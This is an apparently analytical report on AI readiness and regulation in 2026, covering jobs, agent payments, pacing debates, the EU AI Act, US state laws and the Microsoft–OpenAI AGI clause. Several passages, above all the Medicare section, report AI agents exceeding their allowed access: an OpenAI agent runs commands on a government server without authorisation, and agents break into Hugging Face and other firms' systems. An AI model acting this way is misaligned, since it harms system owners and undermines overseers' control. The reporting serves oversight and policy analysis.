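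According to 智东西, Lin Dahua said at the Shanghai round table that people in early 2023 had overestimated the danger of AI replacing them, because it had so far changed how people worked more than it had eliminated jobs. The economist Daron Acemoglu, known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim that AI is likely to displace 10 percent of jobs within the next decade. Both could be right, since Lin was describing the past three years and Acemoglu the next ten. Guggenheim also reports that more than 200 economists and prominent figures in AI have urged action on the disruption.

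Displacing 10 percent of workers over a decade would mean about 1 percent a year, much less than ordinary turnover in the job market. The damage would depend on who lost their jobs and whether they found comparable work. Firms that stop hiring beginners save money immediately, but in ten years they may have nobody with the experience to check what the machines produce. An individual employer has little reason to prevent this, because the beginners it trains can leave for a competitor.

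### The Medicare files

A case from Australia shows how institutions respond when an AI system does something its developer did not intend. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending, which OpenAI said was part of an internal evaluation (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*). The agent lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health agency, then turned to another government agency, Services Australia, which runs a website of statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

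The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the site's public interface without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI and the government say there is no evidence that it reached personal or patient records.

Emails tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age used to reconstruct the events, show how long each step took:

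| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 15 September | 5 |
| The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies know | About 19 September | 4 |

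OpenAI accounts for about 83 of the 92 days. It discovered the breach only through a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", then took another month to tell the agency. It sent its message to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice.

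In the same report, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a weakness and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If so, the delay from the unread email alone was too long. By the inequality above, Australia was not ready, and it escaped serious harm mainly because the portal held statistics and the agent was looking for an answer rather than trying to do damage.

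The Australian Government had already warned agencies in its *Policy Advisory* on cyber security that advanced AI worsens the danger from known vulnerabilities and outdated systems, and had predicted a "vulnerability storm". Agencies could have found and fixed these weaknesses without waiting for anyone to build AGI or agree on what it means.

Once ministers knew, the government acted fairly quickly. It ordered a review in September and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports plans for mandatory incident reporting and a new regulator, with a bill due in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, and that the government kept the review's findings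 secret. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

OpenAI apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff could now stop training if a model accessed the internet in ways it shouldn't, according to Xinhua. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting. Until the law changes, companies decide for themselves whether to tell anyone.

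Prime Minister Albanese called the hack minor, and given what the agent took, he was probably right. Still, the case shows that AI can affect an institution that hasn't adopted it. The agent came from an OpenAI evaluation, so it made no difference whether Services Australia used the company's products. One minor case can't show how Australia would cope with a serious one, or whether other countries would do better.

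### Payments for customers who aren't people

In Shanghai, Zhao Deli gave a more ordinary example of a system that isn't ready, the one we use for payments. Asked what people would realize in five years that they had underestimated, he named AI's effect on how society operates. He pointed out that the whole payment system assumes a human customer, and asked how an agent is supposed to pay for something.

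When a person pays by phone, a fingerprint or code shows that the account owner approved this purchase at this price. An agent told to "book a cheap hotel near the conference" might pay for a room that the owner never saw. If the room can't be refunded, the bank has to decide whether the owner authorised the purchase or only the search. A spending limit or required approval above a certain price would help, but too many approval requests would remove the reason for using an agent. When two agents trade with each other, the same problem arises on both sides.

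Zhao also thought people were overestimating how independently agents would work in businesses. This fits his example, because even a capable agent may have to wait for a person if the bank, hotel or tax office accepts instructions only from people. Banks can change their procedures gradually as agents become common, and a mistaken booking does limited harm in the meantime.

### Is there time to adapt?

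Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most adaptation to be gradual. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption. Adoption is slow however quickly the models improve, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, so that institutions can withstand many kinds of failure.

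Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks there is much less time. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he wrote in January 2026 that it was "deeply unclear" whether society's institutions were mature enough for the power AI would give them. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He points out that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

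That example also shows how the two sides can draw different conclusions from the same facts. AI companies adopted coding models quickly because their staff understood them and could test the results, while most other US firms still don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat the software industry as an exception. Amodei could reply that this exception matters most, because AI that writes code can help develop better AI faster.

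In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A month later the Australian inquiry also recommended placing independent experts inside the leading companies.

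Employees had already called for preparations of this kind. On 28 July, more than 1,200 staff of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

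OpenAI endorsed the idea in similarly conditional terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman was more direct after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said developers might have to slow down so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

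The prisoner's dilemma in that title explains why a company might want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Suppose two companies each choose whether to pace their work or race, and that the numbers show how good each result is for the first company:

| | The other company paces | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| First company paces | 3 | 1 |
| First company races | 4 | 2 |

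Whatever the other company does, the first does better by racing. The other company reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had by pacing. Now suppose they sign an agreement under which inspectors catch a company that races with probability q, and a company they catch pays a penalty F. Racing is then worth 4 − qF or 2 − qF, and pacing is the better choice in both cases if

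qF > 1.

If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty F has to be greater than 4. Better ways to detect secret training would raise q, the chance of catching a cheat, and a treaty or law could raise F. This is a good reason to develop such tools before anyone needs them. The agreement would still not bind a company that never signed it, including one in a country outside it.

Companies don't always behave as the table predicts. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for competitors. An accident can change the numbers in the table, because a company that causes another accident may lose customers or face a hostile government. Such pauses are less useful as a general solution, since they come after the harm and last only as long as the company wants. Leading companies may gain from a coordinated slowdown if it prevents others from catching up,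 so outsiders should have a say in the terms.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Firms' use of AI grew by only 4 percentage points in eight months, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that workplaces change slowly. But the Medicare portal was exposed to a new kind of agent before its operator had adapted, and by Burke's estimate, a weakness has to be repaired within hours. A government could therefore reasonably expect to have years to retrain workers and rewrite payment rules, but still treat computer security as urgent.

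### Deciding before a system is built

Only some of the work on ethics and readiness can sensibly wait until engineers have shown that AGI is feasible. For example, banks can't write good rules for agents' payments until they know how people use agents, and a training programme for jobs that don't yet exist would probably teach the wrong skills.

Consent can't wait in the same way, because people can't meaningfully refuse a technology that already surrounds them. Decisions about how developers train and test a system can't wait either. OpenAI could have restricted the agent's internet access before asking it to research medical spending. xAI could have tested how its image tool responded to requests to undress real people before releasing it to millions of users. In both cases, putting off the question of safety while building or testing the product was itself a choice about safety.

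Deciding early is risky because nobody can foresee every use. A developer who blocked whatever might cause harm would also have blocked some of the tools that blind people now value. An outright ban on AGI would be even harder to draft, since its opponents would first have to agree on what counts as AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' call for specific goals is more practical here. A developer can decide whether a model should clone a voice without the speaker's permission, and a city can decide whether one should watch its streets, without settling what general intelligence is.

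## How law has adapted

A legislature can write rules for particular uses of AI, such as cloning a voice, or for general systems regardless of how people use them. Product safety law has traditionally taken the first approach. The maker of an infusion pump states what the pump is for, and inspectors check that it does this safely. A general model has no stated use to check. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and its developer may never learn that someone used it for hiring.

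The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates both particular uses of AI and general-purpose models. It classes certain uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, as "high-risk" and sets requirements for systems intended for them. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules before passing the law.

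Both sets of rules matter when somebody puts a general system to a high-risk use. An employer that turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants takes over the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amends the Act to require the original provider to help the employer with documents, technical access and information about known faults. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer may then be responsible for a system it cannot properly inspect, although the developer of the underlying model must still document that model for companies that build on it.

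### What counts as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission decided that it could not list all the tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead offer a test that a developer can easily check. A model probably counts as general-purpose if

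- its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission put language first because models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". This fits the training experiments, in which text improved models' performance on pictures much more than the reverse.

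The test depends only on what a model produces. A text model that is extended to accept photographs stays in the same legal category, even if its developer advertises it as multimodal. A robot model that outputs only movements does not meet the test, no matter how many household chores it can do. Benjamin Spiegel, who thinks AGI must be able to repair a car and prepare food, might consider that model closer to AGI than any chatbot.

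The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets the test but isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model that fails the test can still qualify if it is unusually general, which might bring in the robot. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that these exceptions depend on "significant generality", which remains undefined. The test makes most models easier to classify, but hard cases still require a judgment about what "general" means.

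### One model under the tests

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Using the earlier rule of six operations per parameter and token, its training took

6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

This is below the threshold, so the model probably isn't general-purpose in law. It probably would have been a few months earlier, when the Commission's draft put the threshold at 10²², as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) shows. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that several of its smaller examples were academic research models that the law was not meant to cover.

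Suppose the developer retrains the model with 1.2 trillion image tokens added. The total rises to about 1.03 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model now meets the test, even if the pictures leave its ability with text unchanged, as they nearly did in the experiments with blanked-out images. The Commission also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 percent, about the size of the difference between the two versions. The table adds a much larger model.

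| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Likely legal status |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion text tokens | 7.5 × 10²² | Not general-purpose |
| The same, with 1.2 trillion image tokens added | 1.03 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| 100 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose with systemic risk |
| As large, but able only to transcribe speech | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Not general-purpose |

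The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model also poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, the developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

### A threshold that a big cluster passes in a day

The Act reserves the systemic-risk category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text current to 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that they will, which may be before training ends. They can contest the classification by arguing that their model is less capable than its training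 compute would suggest, but not by citing their safeguards.

A threshold measured in computation has real advantages. A developer can estimate it in advance, and nobody has to agree on a theory of intelligence. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. According to Jensen Huang, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a cluster of that size would reach the threshold in

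10²⁵ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁵ seconds,

or about 28 hours. A category meant for the most advanced models may soon contain many ordinary ones.

The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Experts and governments had urged it to do so, but Bertuzzi found that it had not committed to a change. Based on an internal note, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In late July the threshold was still 10²⁵.

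A threshold based only on training computation, even a higher one, would miss improvements that come from giving a finished model better software. Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, without further training. The Act partly addresses this because the Commission may also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact.

### Fines, and the question of unreleased models

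Developers of new general-purpose models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, while those with older models have until August 2027. Only since 2 August 2026 has the Commission been able to enforce the duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes or restrict access to the market, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains. For a company with worldwide annual turnover T, the maximum fine is

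the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million.

For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover rather than a fixed amount. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, enough to matter even to a large developer.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents, because the break-ins had happened during testing.

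Both sides can find support in the text. The Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before their release. But the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, and counts serious cyberattacks related to a model among the incidents that a provider must report. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a compromise in which the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. That is sensible policy, but judges may not accept it as a reading of the law. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the lawyers are right, a company might keep its most capable model for internal use and have to tell the AI Office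 very little about it.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that opening investigations was also possible, which suggests that the October "investigation" was still a set of questions.

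### Faces, voices and pictures

Other parts of the Act depend directly on modality. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. A call centre therefore may not use software that listens for anger in its employees' voices, but this rule does not stop it from using software to look for anger in the wording of their emails. It is less clear what should happen when a general assistant that accepts speech picks up an employee's anger from her tone without being designed to.

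The Act also requires developers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can recognise them. This applied immediately to systems released since 2 August 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for older ones. The rule treats all four kinds of output alike, but some are harder to mark than others. A three-word reply has almost no room for a hidden signal, whereas a photograph contains millions of numbers that can carry one.

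On the same day in December, the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery took effect. Legislators added it after "nudification" apps spread and Grok generated large numbers of sexualised pictures in January. The ban covers realistic images, video and sound that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

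This ban solves the problem of the missing stated use unusually well. If a developer sells an app for undressing people, its purpose is enough to make it illegal. A general image generator has no such purpose, so the ban applies to it if two conditions hold:

1. Users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the forbidden material without major technical changes.
2. The developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people report.

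The developer may keep the tool's ability to generate pictures, and an artist can still use the tool for a landscape. A user who sets out to make a sexual picture of a colleague breaks the law even if the tool is legal.

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for breaches of the general-purpose rules. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep apps that make such images off their services. Developers must provide "reasonable" safeguards, but they do not yet know exactly what the Commission will accept, because it published only draft guidelines on the ban, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

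### High-risk uses have to wait

The same Omnibus that added the ban postponed the rules for high-risk uses. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules were due to take effect, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
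| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses, so its use outside workplaces and schools also doesn't have to meet the new requirements until December 2027. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to some countries not having set up the authorities that would check compliance. Without the standards, a company would struggle to prove that its hiring software complies.

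The delay also has a lasting effect, because developers can keep selling high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules applied, without meeting those rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to release high-risk systems before the rules apply and then change them as little as possible, although AI products usually change too often for that to last.

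Robots will be regulated partly under a different law. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements and requires the Commission to write equivalent safety rules into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. This makes sense for a factory robot arm with a fixed job, but it is a less obvious fit for a household robot that can fold shirts and later learn to handle a kitchen knife.

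### States, promises and companions

The United States has no comprehensive federal equivalent, and states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law covers only general models, meaning those trained on broad data and capable of a wide range of tasks. It does not list modalities, so a large enough robot model could qualify as readily as a chatbot.

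California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Either limit is much shorter than the 83 days OpenAI took to detect the Medicare breach and notify Australia, but the time is counted only from when a developer knows of an incident. California's law also counts loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agent injured nobody, so the company might not have had to report a similar breach in California.

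At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It lacks the penalty that made slowing down worthwhile in the earlier example of two competing companies, so it relies on reputation and the fear of stricter law later.

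China and California have regulated some AI systems by the role they play for their users, which avoids having to decide how intelligent the systems are. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft regulations for services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people through text, images, sound or video. The regulations took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025 to address a similar concern. Such rules can apply to a modest chatbot that a lonely person has come to depend on, while a far more capable model that only writes code falls outside them.

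The United States and China have also agreed to hold talks on AI. In September the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments can exchange warnings about incidents without agreeing on a name, but a treaty limiting superintelligence would require them to agree on what superintelligence is.

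### A contract that depended on AGI

None of these laws makes a duty depend on whether a system is AGI. The EU and California use the related idea of generality, along with a numerical threshold, and China regulates a type of service. A private contract is the best example of what happens when an obligation does depend on the term.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised the agreement under which OpenAI shared revenue with Microsoft and gave it access to its technology. The payments were to continue until OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts had to verify its declaration (iClarified, 2026).

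The panel addressed a conflict of interest. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year, for example, a verdict of AGI one year earlier would save OpenAI $5 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. But independent experts would still have needed a definition of AGI, and the same system can qualify under one definition but not another. An accountant could at least have checked the $100 billion profit threshold reported in 2024, but a narrow system might meet it if it were profitable enough.

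On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the definition and the process were unchanged, as Willison (2026) recorded. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect. Greg Brockman's remark in September supports that conclusion, since he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

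If the old clause had still been in force when Brockman and Jensen Huang spoke of the AGI era, their remarks could have started a dispute worth billions. Both companies were well advised and had a strong interest in making the clause work, yet they replaced it with dates and a cap within six months. A legislature that made safety duties begin with AGI would have the opposite problem to Microsoft's, because developers would gain by denying that they had reached AGI and could always find a definition under which they had not.

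### Too late, or too early?

Someone who thinks law lags behind AI can cite several dates. The EU's ban on intimate imagery took effect almost eleven months after Grok's sexualised pictures spread on X. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, after OpenAI's agents had entered the Medicare portal in June and attacked Hugging Face in July. The high-risk rules for hiring software will not apply until more than three years after the AI Act entered into force.

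The opposite complaint is that legislators act before they understand the technology and then get stuck with the wrong categories. The EU's record also supports this. The first draft of its law largely overlooked general models, the threshold for systemic risk looked outdated within three years, and the high-risk rules arrived before the standards companies needed to comply with them.

These complaints call for different remedies. Numbers such as 10²⁵ will go out of date, so they belong in rules that a regulator can change quickly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. Full enforcement is reasonable for the duties to test models and report incidents, but enforcing an old threshold more strictly would mainly create paperwork for developers of ordinary models. A ban on a specific harm is likely to last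 longer. The rule on intimate imagery should still make sense when image generators work quite differently, because it describes what happens to the person in the picture.

Early law also helps by giving regulators the authority to ask questions, even when its categories are imperfect. The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, whereas Australia had to wait for OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare breach. But Virkkunen admitted to ECO and other journalists that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Even when the law requires developers to report incidents, they can't report those they haven't noticed, so regulators also need to check how closely developers watch their agents.
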